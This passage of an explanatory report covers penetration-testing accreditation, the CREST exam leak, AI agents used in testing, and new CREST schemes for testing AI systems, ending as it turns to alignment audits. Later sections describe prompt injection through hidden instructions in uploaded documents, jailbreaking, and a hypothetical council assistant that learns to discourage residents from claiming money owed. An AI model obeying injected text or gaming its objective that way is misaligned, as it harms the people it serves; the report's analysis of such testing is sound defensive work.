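More recent allegations concern compliance audits, not penetration tests. In March 2026, an anonymous group calling itself DeepDelver accused Delve, an American company that automates compliance work, of producing fake evidence and sending clients to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. These included SOC 2 reports, which companies use to show customers that they protect data. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the group, which describes itself as former customers, alleges that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical apart from the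 client's name and logo. Nobody has yet established that the allegations are true. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable themselves.

### An experiment on who chooses the auditor

The strongest evidence on this incentive comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their auditors. The accreditation scheme looks strict on paper. Each audit team had to meet technical standards and be recertified every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

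For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the usual system. For the other, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
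- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and the researchers estimated that a proper audit of most plants cost more than that. Auditors presumably skipped some measurements and made up the figures.

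Auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass under the new system. Many worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and the same auditor reported more honestly when the plant had not chosen and paid them. So the false reports were not mainly due to a lack of skill, and a harder exam would not have prevented them. Plants under the new system also reduced pollution, probably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

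Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The repeat readings could have been a strong deterrent even though engineers checked only 20% of the auditors' readings. An auditor who invented five readings had about a 67% chance of having at least one checked, and an auditor who invented ten had about an 89% chance.

The findings may not carry over fully to penetration testing. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a week later and expect a similar figure, but a second tester may find different weaknesses through skill or luck, even if the first was honest. Penetration test reports also usually list problems rather than give a pass or fail, and many clients want to find those problems. The incentive is probably strongest where a test is a condition of something else, such as access to a shared government network. Several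 clients in the British interviews called that arrangement punitive because findings made them look bad beside similar organisations.

A client that can't easily choose a lenient firm can still narrow the scope of the test, as some public bodies reportedly did under CHECK. One client told Knowles and colleagues that it preferred a wide scope, because one large test was cheaper than a compulsory test and a separate voluntary one. That saving gives clients a good reason to be honest about scope, but only if findings outside the compulsory part don't count against them.

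### What accreditation does well

Most of what an accreditor checks matters to a client, even though it does not concern how many weaknesses a firm finds. A penetration testing firm ends a job with a document explaining how to break into its client's systems. If the firm stores that document carelessly, the client may be worse off than with no test. CREST's checks on data protection and staff vetting help because a client could not easily make them itself before signing a contract.

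An accreditor can also require every firm to show a valid insurance policy without judging the firm's technical skill. Insurance matters because a tester who crashes a payroll system could cause more damage than a small firm can pay for.

CREST also requires each member firm to have a complaints procedure, and a client dissatisfied with the firm's answer can ask CREST for an independent decision. Knowles and colleagues regard this as one of the British industry's successes. They also describe cases where clear rules would help, mostly in tests that try to trick a client's employees. Clients sometimes asked for the names of employees who had fallen for the trick or had the worst passwords. Of the 12 people who gave a clear answer, seven said they withheld names and five said they did not. Several providers wanted a written code of ethics for such tests, and two of them thought it should come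 from CREST.

Some evidence also suggests that compulsory scans remove the flaws they reliably detect. All six companies required BuggyCart to fix three flaws before they would certify it: a database without a password, directories that anyone could browse, and an outdated debugging feature called TRACE. Rahaman and colleagues then ran light checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments. None had either of the first two flaws, and 4% had TRACE switched on. By contrast, 14% did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, the flaw that every scanner had missed, and 63% loaded scripts from other sites without checking them, which only company A had treated as a failure.

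The comparison is rough because the researchers assumed, but could not confirm, that these websites had passed a scan, and because sensible default settings may explain why some flaws were rare. At least one flaw that should have disqualified a website from certification appeared on 86% of them, although the unchecked scripts account for much of that figure.

An accreditor's strongest power is to remove a bad firm, but it is hard to find out how often any accreditor does so. The card council told Rahaman and colleagues that it routinely warns scanning vendors or removes them from its list after feedback from customers, but their paper gives no numbers. Customer feedback is also a weak check because a merchant who wanted an easy certificate and got one has no reason to complain.

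NCSC is in a better position because it can read CHECK reports without waiting for a complaint. Cradduck's account of weak reports and more frequent reviews doesn't include the number of reports NCSC has reviewed or firms it has removed. A count of removals would be hard to interpret in any case, as ten in a year could mean strict supervision or many poor firms. It would be more useful for NCSC to publish the share of randomly sampled reports that fell below its standard each year, which it could do without naming a firm or customer.

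## What happened when the exam answers leaked?

In August 2020, somebody posted hundreds of files online, including notes on CREST's two advanced exams, the Certified exams in infrastructure and web applications. Some of the files carried the branding of NCC Group, a Manchester security company and founding member of CREST. An exam pass is poor evidence of skill if the candidate saw the answers beforehand, so CREST had to find out whether anyone had. It also had to investigate NCC Group, a major member whose directors included the chair of CREST's British arm.

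### The leak

The files appeared on Dropbox and the code-sharing site GitHub. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, which follows reporting by The Register, describes a folder marked "cheatsheets" and step-by-step guidance on passing the exams. An account created in July had also posted CREST's multiple-choice questions with answers. One file, notes.txt, advertised a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time", which readers could book by speaking to their line manager.

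A clone would presumably be a copy of the exam's target machines that candidates could use to rehearse the attacks. If the note was genuine, managers at some firm knew about the copy and were helping staff to use it.

Both organisations played down the leak at first. CREST told The Register that the files were mainly a member's internal training material, with a small amount of old exam content no longer in use. NCC Group said they were a mixture of its own old training documents and material that was unrelated or wrongly attributed to it.

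CREST suspended two exams and planned to update them over three to four weeks, according to Immersive Labs' *CREST cancellations expose a wider problem with perception of cyber skills* (2020). Mark Turner, the NCC Group director who chaired CREST GB, withdrew from the matter. CREST appointed an outside investigator, and the NCSC, which accepted the exams for CHECK, began its own inquiry.

The pandemic makes it hard to say how much the suspension disrupted testers. CREST had already closed its exam centres in Britain, the United States and Singapore for part of 2020. Under CREST's *Exam Validity Extensions*, certificates due to expire between 18 March and 31 December that year were extended by six months. CREST's *The Script Bulletin* (2021) attributes the closures to Covid and dates the reopening of British practical exams to 15 June 2021.

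### The verdict

CREST published its conclusions in August 2021, a year after the leak. The fullest account is Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*. The investigator, who had no previous connection with CREST, NCC Group or the security industry, went through about 400 files and found 25 with concerning content, including "brain dumps", in which candidates write down what they remember of an exam. The investigator also interviewed 22 people in confidence and ordered a review of NCC Group's training material.

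CREST concluded that NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and non-disclosure agreements twice between 2012 and 2014. One employee had improperly discussed the exams, and another person had made notes based on them. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible", meaning that the company had to answer for its employees' conduct even if it had not ordered it. The conduct did not meet the threshold for expulsion, so CREST instead imposed new requirements for security and internal processes.

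NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements. It stressed that the conduct had not continued after 2014 and that the investigator had found no evidence that the firm knew about or condoned it, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage.

Some testers believed that much more had gone on. The Pwnie Awards, a satirical prize in the security community, nominated NCC Group for "Most Epic Fail". The nomination, *The 2020 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (2020), alleges that the firm had made step-by-step guides, prefilled tests and mock-up labs for its staff. A joke nomination is weak evidence, but notes.txt also suggests an arrangement that managers helped to run, whereas CREST found lapses by a few individuals. NCC Group did not mention the note in its 2021 statement.

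The investigator's full report might settle this, but CREST withheld it. According to Pwnie Awards' *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (2021), the report was confidential because of how the investigator had collected the data. Promising confidentiality was reasonable, since employees might not have spoken about their employer otherwise. But outsiders can't check whether any witness had seen the clone, or what they said about it. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* reports that nobody established who posted the files, so that person may never have given evidence.

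The finding that nobody gained an advantage is also weaker than it sounds. PortSwigger reports that CREST saw no "anomalies" suggesting that NCC Group's candidates had benefited, but not how anyone looked for them. Comparing pass rates would be an obvious first check, but it could miss an advantage. If half of all candidates normally pass, and a firm sends 50, ten of whom have a walkthrough that guarantees a pass, the firm's expected pass rate rises from 50% to 60%. Chance alone typically moves the pass rate of 50 candidates by about seven points in either direction, so 60% would not stand out. Good training could also explain an above-average pass rate.

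CREST's president, Ian Glover, announced his retirement in June 2021, before the investigation had finished. The Pwnie nomination presented this as a typical response to a scandal. Glover said he had been planning it for some time, which is plausible after almost 13 years in the post.

### Why answers are worth sharing

A practical exam is expensive to build. Someone has to design a network of vulnerable machines, check that a competent candidate can exploit them in the time allowed, and make sure nothing breaks during the exam. The old system was also expensive to run. According to AWS, assessors travelled to each venue and set up the connection to a private data centre by hand.

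An examiner who has paid for a set of targets will want to reuse them, and each reuse makes a description of them more valuable. A leaked multiple-choice question can be replaced by writing another, but replacing a leaked network may mean building a new one. Changing the trophies is easy but doesn't help much, because a walkthrough shows how to reach them.

Large employers can benefit most. Suppose each candidate remembers a random fifth of the tasks well enough to write them down. A freelancer's notes then cover 20% of the exam, while a small firm that has sent two candidates can put together 36% of it and a large firm that has sent ten can put together 89%. This can happen without planning, because colleagues naturally talk after an exam, and a senior tester helping a junior one prepare will find it hard to forget what came up.

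Legitimate training can also look very similar to training based on the exam itself. A firm is allowed to build a practice lab from CREST's published syllabus, but not from what its staff remember of the exam, and the two labs might contain many of the same weaknesses. CREST seems to have recognised the problem. Glover told Muncaster that one benefit of the investigation was recognising that members needed clearer guidance on acceptable training.

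Candidates without a large employer have fewer ways to practise. One of them complained in a question-and-answer document from CREST (2024) that approved courses were prohibitively expensive and that a recommended practice lab was nothing like the Registered exam. The candidate wrote that the only realistic practice was to sit the exam several times, which CREST discouraged. CREST replied that it was recruiting more training providers. Secrecy therefore gives an advantage to people who work alongside past candidates, even when everyone obeys the rules.

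An examiner can reduce the problem by running several versions of the exam. With four versions assigned at random, the notes of the ten candidates in the example would cover about 40% of any one version instead of 89%. But the examiner would have to build four networks and make them equally hard. One candidate has already asked CREST how it could treat two Registered passes as equal when the exam had changed between them. CREST answered that it monitors performance and other measures to keep the exams consistent.

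### Who examines the examiner?

Testing firms fund CREST through membership fees, elect its councils and employ the assessors who help write and mark its exams. NCC Group was one of these voting members when CREST investigated it.

Glover defended the arrangement partly by pointing out that every member pays the same fee, whatever its size, a rule CREST adopted at its foundation to help avoid conflicts of interest. The rule offers real protection. CREST had welcomed its 200th member company shortly before the leak, so NCC Group's fee was only about half a percent of the total. However, a firm with many testers presumably pays for many exams, and losing a well-known founding member would have hurt CREST's reputation with buyers as well as its income.

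Glover also argued that the investigator was independent, but the investigator only gathered the facts. A panel from CREST's elected executive, whom Glover called NCC Group's "industry peers", examined the report and made the recommendations. Those peers competed with NCC Group, which gave them a reason to be harsh, though they may also have had a reason to be lenient if they suspected that their own staff kept similar notes.

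There is a good case for letting the industry run its exams. Only experienced testers can write a realistic exam or judge a borderline answer, and most of them work for testing firms. Member firms also want the certificate to keep its value, since their staff hold it and clients pay for it. Glover told Muncaster that no company wants an employee to pass an exam by cheating.

That is true of the members as a group, but a single firm's interests are more mixed. A firm that needs one more qualified team leader to take on government work gains immediately if a candidate passes, while all the members share the damage to the certificate. A body that depends on its members has to punish such a firm anyway. CREST penalized NCC Group, but it withheld the evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the penalty was lenient.

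Brian Honan, the founder of a security consultancy, told Muncaster that the industry lacked accountability for individuals, firms and certification bodies, and pointed to professions that can force people and companies to stop practising. The SANS Institute, which sells its own training and certificates, suggested that outside organisations accredit certification bodies and audit them frequently.

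In 2022, the accounting firm EY agreed to pay US regulators $100 million after employees cheated on ethics exams and misled investigators, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The decision to punish EY rested with outside regulators, not with a panel elected by other accounting firms. Having a regulator didn't prevent the cheating, however, and the penalties aren't directly comparable because EY's conduct went further than anything CREST found at NCC Group.

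NCSC came closest to that role in the CREST affair. It could have stopped accepting CREST's exams for CHECK, which would have hurt CREST far more than losing one member. Neither Muncaster nor PortSwigger reports what NCSC's inquiry concluded.

### Changes since the leak

CREST refreshed the affected exams soon after the leak but did not release new versions of the two Certified practicals until the summer of 2024. In a presentation that spring, CREST (2024) attributed the overhaul to Covid and a demand for modernisation, without mentioning the leak.

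The new system does address the effort that encourages reuse. CREST can now create exam networks on demand in the cloud, and told candidates that releasing updated content would take significantly less effort. AWS says deploying an exam environment takes 80% less effort. But neither source gives a schedule for replacing the targets or the number of versions in use. CREST did promise to update the candidate's attack machine every year, but that doesn't make an old walkthrough less useful.

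Wider access also makes the exams harder to keep secret. Candidates can now sit the practicals on any day, so each version probably reaches more people in a month than it used to, and CREST would have to replace targets faster to keep the same level of protection.

Candidates can upload up to 100 megabytes of files before the exam. This makes the exam more realistic, since real testers work with their notes open, but it also lets someone with a walkthrough upload it instead of memorising it. CREST archives the uploaded files for three months, which would let it search them for leaked material, though it hasn't told candidates that it does.

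CREST's *Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2023) now bars candidates from documenting exam content for any purpose or coaching future candidates on it. Each exam contains unique information that CREST can use to trace a leak to its source. This should catch a candidate who copies text or saves a file, but probably not one who describes the route through the exam to a colleague. Candidates who break the agreement can lose all their CREST certificates and face a ban of up to five years, and CREST may pass the full details to NCSC.

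In February 2024, CREST also clarified that people could be sanctioned for using unauthorised material to prepare for its exams. Its current code of conduct for certificate holders (CREST, 2026) allows it to revoke their certificates and bar them from its exams indefinitely. Sanctions for using such material matter because, in a large firm, many more people may read a set of notes than write one.

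CREST has asked less of employers. Glover said CREST was adding declarations about training material to the accreditation process. A firm could easily sign a false declaration, but it would then find it harder to argue that it had never considered the matter.

When CREST appoints an independent investigator, its whistleblowing policy now provides a separate email address that only the investigator can read. According to the Pwnie Awards, people with evidence for the NCC Group investigation had to send it to a Gmail inbox. The policy accepts anonymous reports but describes them as "less credible", which could discourage a junior tester from reporting a large employer.

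The firms' role in running CREST has hardly changed. The 2022 and 2026 editions of CREST's *Conflict of Interest and Impartiality Policy* both define an assessor as someone CREST engages from a member company. Under CREST's (2025) rules for its regional councils, members elect representatives from among themselves, with one vote per firm. Councillors must declare their interests and can serve at most six years in a row. The term limit doesn't seem to be a response to the leak, since Turner retired by rotation after six years on the British executive.

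CREST's staff have the final say over the councils' recommendations, and its chief executive interviews shortlisted candidates. A council may co-opt up to five people, who could include buyers or government representatives. But buyers have no guaranteed seat, even though they rely on the certificates and have no staff sitting the exams.

CREST's *International Vision Regional Focus* lists the chief executive of a testing firm as chair of the International Council and an NCC Group manager as chair of the group on threat intelligence. Neither appointment is improper, since NCC Group remained a member and its staff have the same right to take part as other members' staff.

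The UK Cyber Security Council, which awards the professional titles, is partly outside this structure. But CREST was one of the 16 organisations that helped set it up, and CREST still runs some of the exams the council relies on.

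## How are the schemes changing now that AI does the testing and is itself tested?

CREST's exams measure what a person can do alone. In some of the tests that clients buy, AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps, now do part of the search for vulnerabilities. Clients have also begun to ask for tests of their own AI systems. In 2026 CREST created one accreditation for firms that use AI in their tests and another for firms that test AI. Most of the public information about these accreditations concerns how a firm manages the work, with much less about what its testers or tools will find.

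### AI agents on the university network

When ten professionals attacked the university network in 2025, Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents against it from an identical computer and scored them the same way. Of the six existing set-ups they tried, two refused the task, one got stuck while mapping the network, and the other three finished behind most or all of the people.

ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers built, did much better. A supervising model divides the job among sub-agents and writes instructions for each, and a separate module checks every finding before submitting it. One version ran on GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

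| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Average person | 7.1 | 6.9 | 61.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. But the agents raised far more false alarms: the researchers rejected 14 of their 41 submissions, against two of the professionals' 71. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a default password after the server returned "200 OK", the web's code for success. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

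Agents and people also missed different things. Eight of the ten people took control of a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a remote control tool with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled with the interface, reported some minor misconfigurations in TinyPilot and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS used a command-line tool instead of a browser to get into the old management controller, which none of the ten people could get into.

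That makes a combination attractive, although it would still have missed most of the network's weaknesses. The people found 49 different weaknesses, and the one in the old controller brings the total to at least 50. The average person and the better version of ARTEMIS would together have reported about 16, or a third, even if their findings had not overlapped.

The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour in model fees and the mixed version $59, while Lin and colleagues put an American tester's salary at about $60 an hour. The agents' figures don't include the cost of the person who watched every session, ready to stop it, or of the university IT employee who monitored the network. A firm using an agent to test a client's payroll system would presumably want similar supervision.

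The exact ranking deserves little weight because the researchers who built ARTEMIS also graded its findings, and each version attacked the network only once. The models are more than a year old and current ones are considerably stronger, so the results are better read as what agents could do in late 2025 than as a limit on what they can do.

### Exam tasks and real jobs

The same study offers a small test of whether exam-style tasks predict how well an agent will do on a job. Lin and colleagues ran the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS on Cybench, a set of "capture the flag" challenges that work much like the trophy tasks in CREST's practical exams. ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of them, and CyAgent, a simpler program running on the same model, solved 45.9%. The researchers attributed the difference to chance.

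On the university network, the same two agents scored 53.2 and 19.4. ARTEMIS worked for the full period, while CyAgent reported that it was finished in under two hours. CyAgent running on Claude Sonnet 4 solved only 35% of the challenges but did slightly better on the network than CyAgent with GPT-5. These are too few agents to establish a correlation, but the results fit the complaint that short tasks with planted answers don't measure how well someone plans a long job.

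The researchers then chose four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They had the GPT-5 version look for each one five times, for up to two hours per attempt, with hints ranging from a detailed description to only the name of the machine. It found the intended weakness in 8 of the 20 attempts, and found each of the four at least once. Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent could carry out the attacks but often failed to recognise what was worth attacking.

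Exam questions remove part of that difficulty by naming the vulnerable machine. An AI agent running on a current model could probably pass an exam made up mainly of known weaknesses and hidden trophies, though neither CREST nor The Cyber Scheme appears to have published a trial of this. A pass would be weaker evidence of skill than it seems, for the same reason that a person's pass is.

### How testing firms use AI

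CREST's own survey suggests that most firms use AI, but not mainly for attacking. Jones (2026), in *CREST Research*, reports that 69% of 62 providers in 19 countries used AI in penetration testing, and that 76% had increased their use over the past year. The second figure is higher, so it is probably a share of AI users only, or covers AI use anywhere in the business.

The survey drew on firms that CREST accredits, and CREST now sells an accreditation for using AI, so CREST had an interest in finding rapid adoption. Firms that use AI may also have been more likely to respond. Even if the sample of 62 had been random, the 69% could be off by about 12 points in either direction.

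According to CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, 47% of firms used AI for reporting, 44% for scanning and listing services, and 9% for autonomous testing by agents. Jones adds that most of this AI work is done with general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which summarise data and draft text that a tester can check. At a roundtable of CREST members in Abu Dhabi, some said that AI had shortened preparation and reporting from weeks to days. One participant said "The AI guard rail is me" when describing their firm's safeguards.

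Firms that run threat-led exercises, mostly for banks, use AI more but seldom let it act alone. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, describes a second CREST survey, in which 81% of 26 such providers had gone beyond experimenting with AI. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered questions about autonomy let AI test on its own, but one commercial provider did. Asked which uses most clearly needed a client's explicit approval, 92% of the firms chose sending client information to an outside AI service and 62% chose autonomous testing.

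Keeping a person in charge can make a red team exercise less realistic. If an agent has to wait for approval at each step, the attack is slower than a criminal's might be, and the bank's defenders get more time to notice it. The CREST study recommends that firms record such changes and consider how they affect the conclusions. This is sensible, because the client would otherwise overrate its own defences.

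Surveys from training and software companies similarly suggest that practitioners use AI heavily but check its results unevenly. In a 2026 survey of 536 practitioners cited in SANS Institute's *SEC536*, 61% used AI in red team work, up from a minority the year before. *AI pentesting in 2026*, from Pentest-Tools.com, reports that 88% of 158 practitioners had encountered results that needed significant manual validation. Only 20.3% had a workflow for sorting large numbers of AI-generated findings. The company sells testing tools and benefits from worry about false alarms, but Lin and colleagues' rejection figures are consistent with its results.

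### What the certificate still shows

A CREST certificate reflects how a person works without AI. Candidates can't consult a large model during the practical exams because they have no internet access and the files they may upload are far too small to hold a capable model.

There is a good argument for continuing to examine testers without AI help. Someone who can exploit a weakness unaided should be better at telling whether an agent has really done so, and the client's contract is still with a firm whose staff answer for the report. CHECK already holds its team leader accountable for the test whatever tools are used, and an agent would presumably count as a tool.

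The exams poorly test a candidate's ability to check an agent's work, which is a different task from searching for vulnerabilities. A tester using an agent has to reject false alarms, notice which machines the agent never examined, and stop it before it damages something. CREST's published sample questions include neither a secure machine nor a list of findings in which some are wrong.

Suppose the strong and weak testers in the earlier council website example each get an agent that finds the weakness six times in ten (again an invented figure), whether or not the tester finds it. The table gives the chance that a clean report is wrong.

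| | Strong tester | Weak tester | Council can't tell which |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 9% | 41% | 29% |
| Agent, and the tester accepts all its true findings | 4% | 22% | 14% |
| Agent, and the tester wrongly dismisses half of them | 7% | 33% | 22% |

The certificate matters less to the council when testers have an agent and use it well. If the correlation between exam and performance is 0.3, hiring a certificate holder lowers the chance of a wrong clean report from 14% to 12% with the agent, and from 29% to 25% without it. Much of the agent's benefit disappears if testers throw away half of what it gets right, and the exam doesn't identify testers who would do that. The agent would also help less if it and the tester tended to miss the same weaknesses.

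### CREST's requirements for firms that use AI

CREST opened applications for its first AI accreditation on 28 July 2026, when over 50 members had already begun the process, according to Simpson (2026). Its general requirements for all service providers now include Domain 7, on responsible AI use, which covers governance, oversight and transparency. Its penetration testing standard now has an Annex B on using AI during tests.

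Annex B is optional, so a firm can keep its ordinary accreditation and use AI on its clients' systems without applying for the extra module. Buyers who care whether a firm has the module have to ask.

CREST publishes a list of its standards but emails the text only to people who fill in a form, according to its *Our Accreditation Standards*. Its public descriptions of Domain 7 and Annex B list the subjects covered but not the individual clauses. CREST publishes the nine principles behind them in full, worded as promises by the firm.

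| Principle | What the firm promises |
|---|---|
| Accountability and governance | To define what the AI is for and assess how it could affect the client |
| Transparency | To tell clients about AI use that may affect the service, their data or their risk |
| Documentation | To keep records of how it used AI and validated the results |
| Boundaries and control | To have competent staff review outputs and intervene, and to keep the AI within scope |
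| Data handling | To tell clients whether their data may train models or leave agreed countries |
| Security and confidentiality | To protect client data, prompts and outputs |
| Secure development | To review and maintain its AI tools so that they stay reliable |
| Supply chain | To identify important outside AI suppliers and assess the risks |
| Resilience | To plan, where practical, for an AI system becoming unavailable |

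Most of these promises protect the client's data or keep the AI under control. This matters because a tester who pastes a client's passwords into a public chatbot may do more harm than one who misses a flaw, and the client is unlikely to find out about the leak. But none of the promises commits a firm to measuring how many weaknesses its AI misses or how many false ones it reports. The closest is the promise to keep tools reliable, which sets no numerical standard.

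An accreditor could measure this more easily for an agent than for a person. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $291 for a 16-hour run, so 20 runs against a network with planted flaws would cost under $6,000 in model fees. Repeated runs would also help distinguish skill from luck, which was impossible for the ten professionals because each did only one job.

The result would apply only to the tool and model tested, and a supplier might replace the model a few months later. The card industry's experience suggests that vendors may also tune their tools to the accreditor's targets, and that they may overlook serious flaws their tools detect, as four of the companies that scanned BuggyCart did.

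UKAS and DAkkS, the national accreditation bodies of Britain and Germany, oversee organisations that inspect and certify, and have taken a different approach to AI in testing. In *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), they explain how existing requirements, which don't mention particular technologies, may apply to assessors who use AI, and they add no new ones. This approach has some appeal for penetration testing too. NCSC already requires CHECK testers to confirm weaknesses whenever possible and to interpret what their tools produce, and a language model's output needs that at least as much as a scanner's. The older rules help less with agents that act on their own. The blog post *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026) reports that OWASP published a governance standard for autonomous testing platforms in April 2026, and calls the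 standard both unusual and flawed.

Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names the first ten accredited firms: Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. They make up at most 2% of the more than 500 firms CREST accredits. It is too early to conclude much from that share, and without a count of unsuccessful applicants, we can't tell how demanding the assessment was.

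CREST wrote the requirements with a working group drawn from the industry, and Simpson's announcement offered the founding cohort a chance to help shape how AI assurance develops. The firms being assessed will therefore influence the next version of the rules, as they already do for the exams.

Sims reports in *CREST introduces inaugural AI additions to cyber security standards* that CREST can discipline a firm that breaks the requirements, because they come under its existing complaints process. A client can use that process only if it knows what the firm did, so the duty to disclose AI use may be the most useful of the nine promises.

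Kucinic, in *What CREST's New Accreditation Means for Cybersecurity*, tells clients of Packetlabs, an accredited firm, that its testing is 95% manual, that AI works under a tester's direct oversight, and that client data never reaches public AI services. Packetlabs puts these commitments in its statements of work, so clients can enforce them without CREST's help. Every tester there holds at least the OSCP. Packetlabs is advertising, but its approach shows how much weight the personal certificate still carries, because an OSCP holder decides whether the AI's finding is real.

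### Accreditation to test AI systems

Suppose the council's benefits website now has an AI assistant that can answer questions and look up a resident's claim. An ordinary penetration tester would check the website's logins and access rights. The assistant gives attackers new ways in. The best known is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction.

CREST launched its Security Testing of AI accreditation in August 2026. It is for firms that test systems built on generative AI and large language models (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Applicants need not already be CREST members, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. But they must hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time.

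CREST assesses the firm's technical expertise, its testers' competence, its methods and tools, its quality controls, its process for identifying AI-specific risks, and the evidence behind its conclusions. It treats the model as only one of the things to attack. The table shows the parts of a system that Tarre lists, with an example of what could go wrong with each in the council's assistant.

| Part of the system | Possible weakness in the council's assistant |
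|---|---|
| Prompts and system instructions | A resident's message persuades the assistant to ignore the council's rules |
| Retrieval and data sources | An uploaded letter contains hidden instructions, which the model follows when it reads the letter |
| Memory | Details from one resident's conversation turn up in another's |
| Tools, plugins and APIs | The assistant can change bank details when it only needs to read claims |
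| Orchestration (the software that decides which model or tool acts next) | A request skips the step that checks who the resident is |
| Downstream systems | The payments system acts on whatever the assistant sends it |

The wide scope makes sense because the damage depends on what the assistant can access. A manipulated assistant that can only talk may embarrass the council, while one with access to payments could lose it money. The scope also suits existing testers, since half the table is a new version of the old question of whether one resident can access another's claim.

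Early commercial results suggest that testers will find many flaws in AI systems. Shadow AI Watch reports that half of the AI penetration tests carried out in 2025 by CyberCX, an Australian and New Zealand firm, produced at least one severe finding, against 26% of its ordinary web application tests. These figures don't establish Shadow AI Watch's conclusion that AI systems have twice the rate of severe vulnerabilities. They count tests rather than systems, and clients may have sent CyberCX the AI systems they worried about most. CyberCX also has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells the tests.

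By November 2026 four firms had the new accreditation: Capture The Bug from New Zealand, Cyberis Reply and CyberLab from Britain, and Swarmnetics from Singapore. Salivio (2026), in *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*, points out that accrediting the tester doesn't make the AI systems it tests secure. None of the four was among the first ten firms accredited for using AI, so none of these early firms could have given a council both assurances.

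### Where are the exams for individuals?

A buyer of a traditional penetration test can ask for a tester who has passed an exam in the relevant discipline. CREST's plans for AI include no equivalent qualification for individuals. The current and planned AI standards listed on its AI Hub, including those for security operations, incident response and threat intelligence, all set requirements for firms.

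CREST can also accredit a firm that employs no one with a CREST qualification. It judges the staff on their skills, experience or any qualifications they hold. For AI testing, an assessor therefore has to judge competence in a new field largely from people's records, without a shared exam to compare them on. The most experienced testers can have at most a few years' practice with language models.

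Training companies have started to offer courses on penetration testing AI systems, such as SANS's SEC536. Attending a course shows only that someone was interested or that their employer paid for it. To show skill, candidates would have to attack an AI system prepared by an examiner and be marked on what they found.

Such an exam would be harder to mark than existing ones. On an ordinary machine, anyone who takes the right steps gets the trophy, but a language model can answer the same message differently each time. If a prompt injection works one time in five, a candidate who tries it once will probably miss it, while one who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. An examiner would have to decide whether persistence is part of the skill. Clients reading a report have the same problem, because a finding may be valid even if it fails when their staff repeat it once.

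### Behaviour that nobody attacked

The new schemes have a larger gap in what they test for. Kucinic's list of AI risks includes prompt injection, data exposure, excessive permissions and insecure integrations. Each is either a way for an outsider to attack the system or a mistake in how its builders connected it. Ankita Dhakar, chief executive of Capture The Bug, told Salivio that AI security also depends on "what someone can manipulate it into doing".

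Some harmful behaviour doesn't require an attacker. For example, a developer might train the council's assistant to resolve enquiries quickly, and the assistant might learn that residents leave sooner when it tells them they probably don't qualify. Every access control would still work. A penetration tester could check every part in the table and correctly report no weaknesses, even though the assistant discourages people from claiming money they are owed.

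Jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, comes closest to testing the model itself. It shows how the model responds to pressure from a user, and a successful attempt reveals something about the limits of its training. But the tester starts with a forbidden result and tries to produce it. To find out whether a model misleads people without being asked to, the tester has to look for behaviour that may appear only in certain conditions and that no one may have thought to forbid.

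CREST's published scope for Security Testing of AI covers only security risks, and its requirements for AI-enabled testing concern the tools a firm uses. Going by these descriptions, a firm could earn both accreditations without ever having looked for deceptive or hidden tendencies in a model. That limit is reasonable for a security body, but a buyer who sees "testing of AI" on a certificate may not know about it.

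## Where does an alignment audit resemble a penetration test, and where does it not?

An alignment auditor searches a model for problems that nobody has listed in advance, much as a penetration tester searches a network. Researchers can plant a hidden tendency in a model to see which auditors find it, as certification examiners set up vulnerable machines for candidates to break into. The main differences are that a tendency is harder to prove than a break-in, and that the company under audit usually decides how much of the evidence outsiders see.

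### One audit, step by step

AI developers usually publish a system card with a new model, a long document describing the tests they ran on it. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did most of the alignment audit itself, in roughly these steps:

1. It assessed the model before letting its own staff use it.
2. It gathered informal reports from pilot users and ran automatic checks on records of their sessions.
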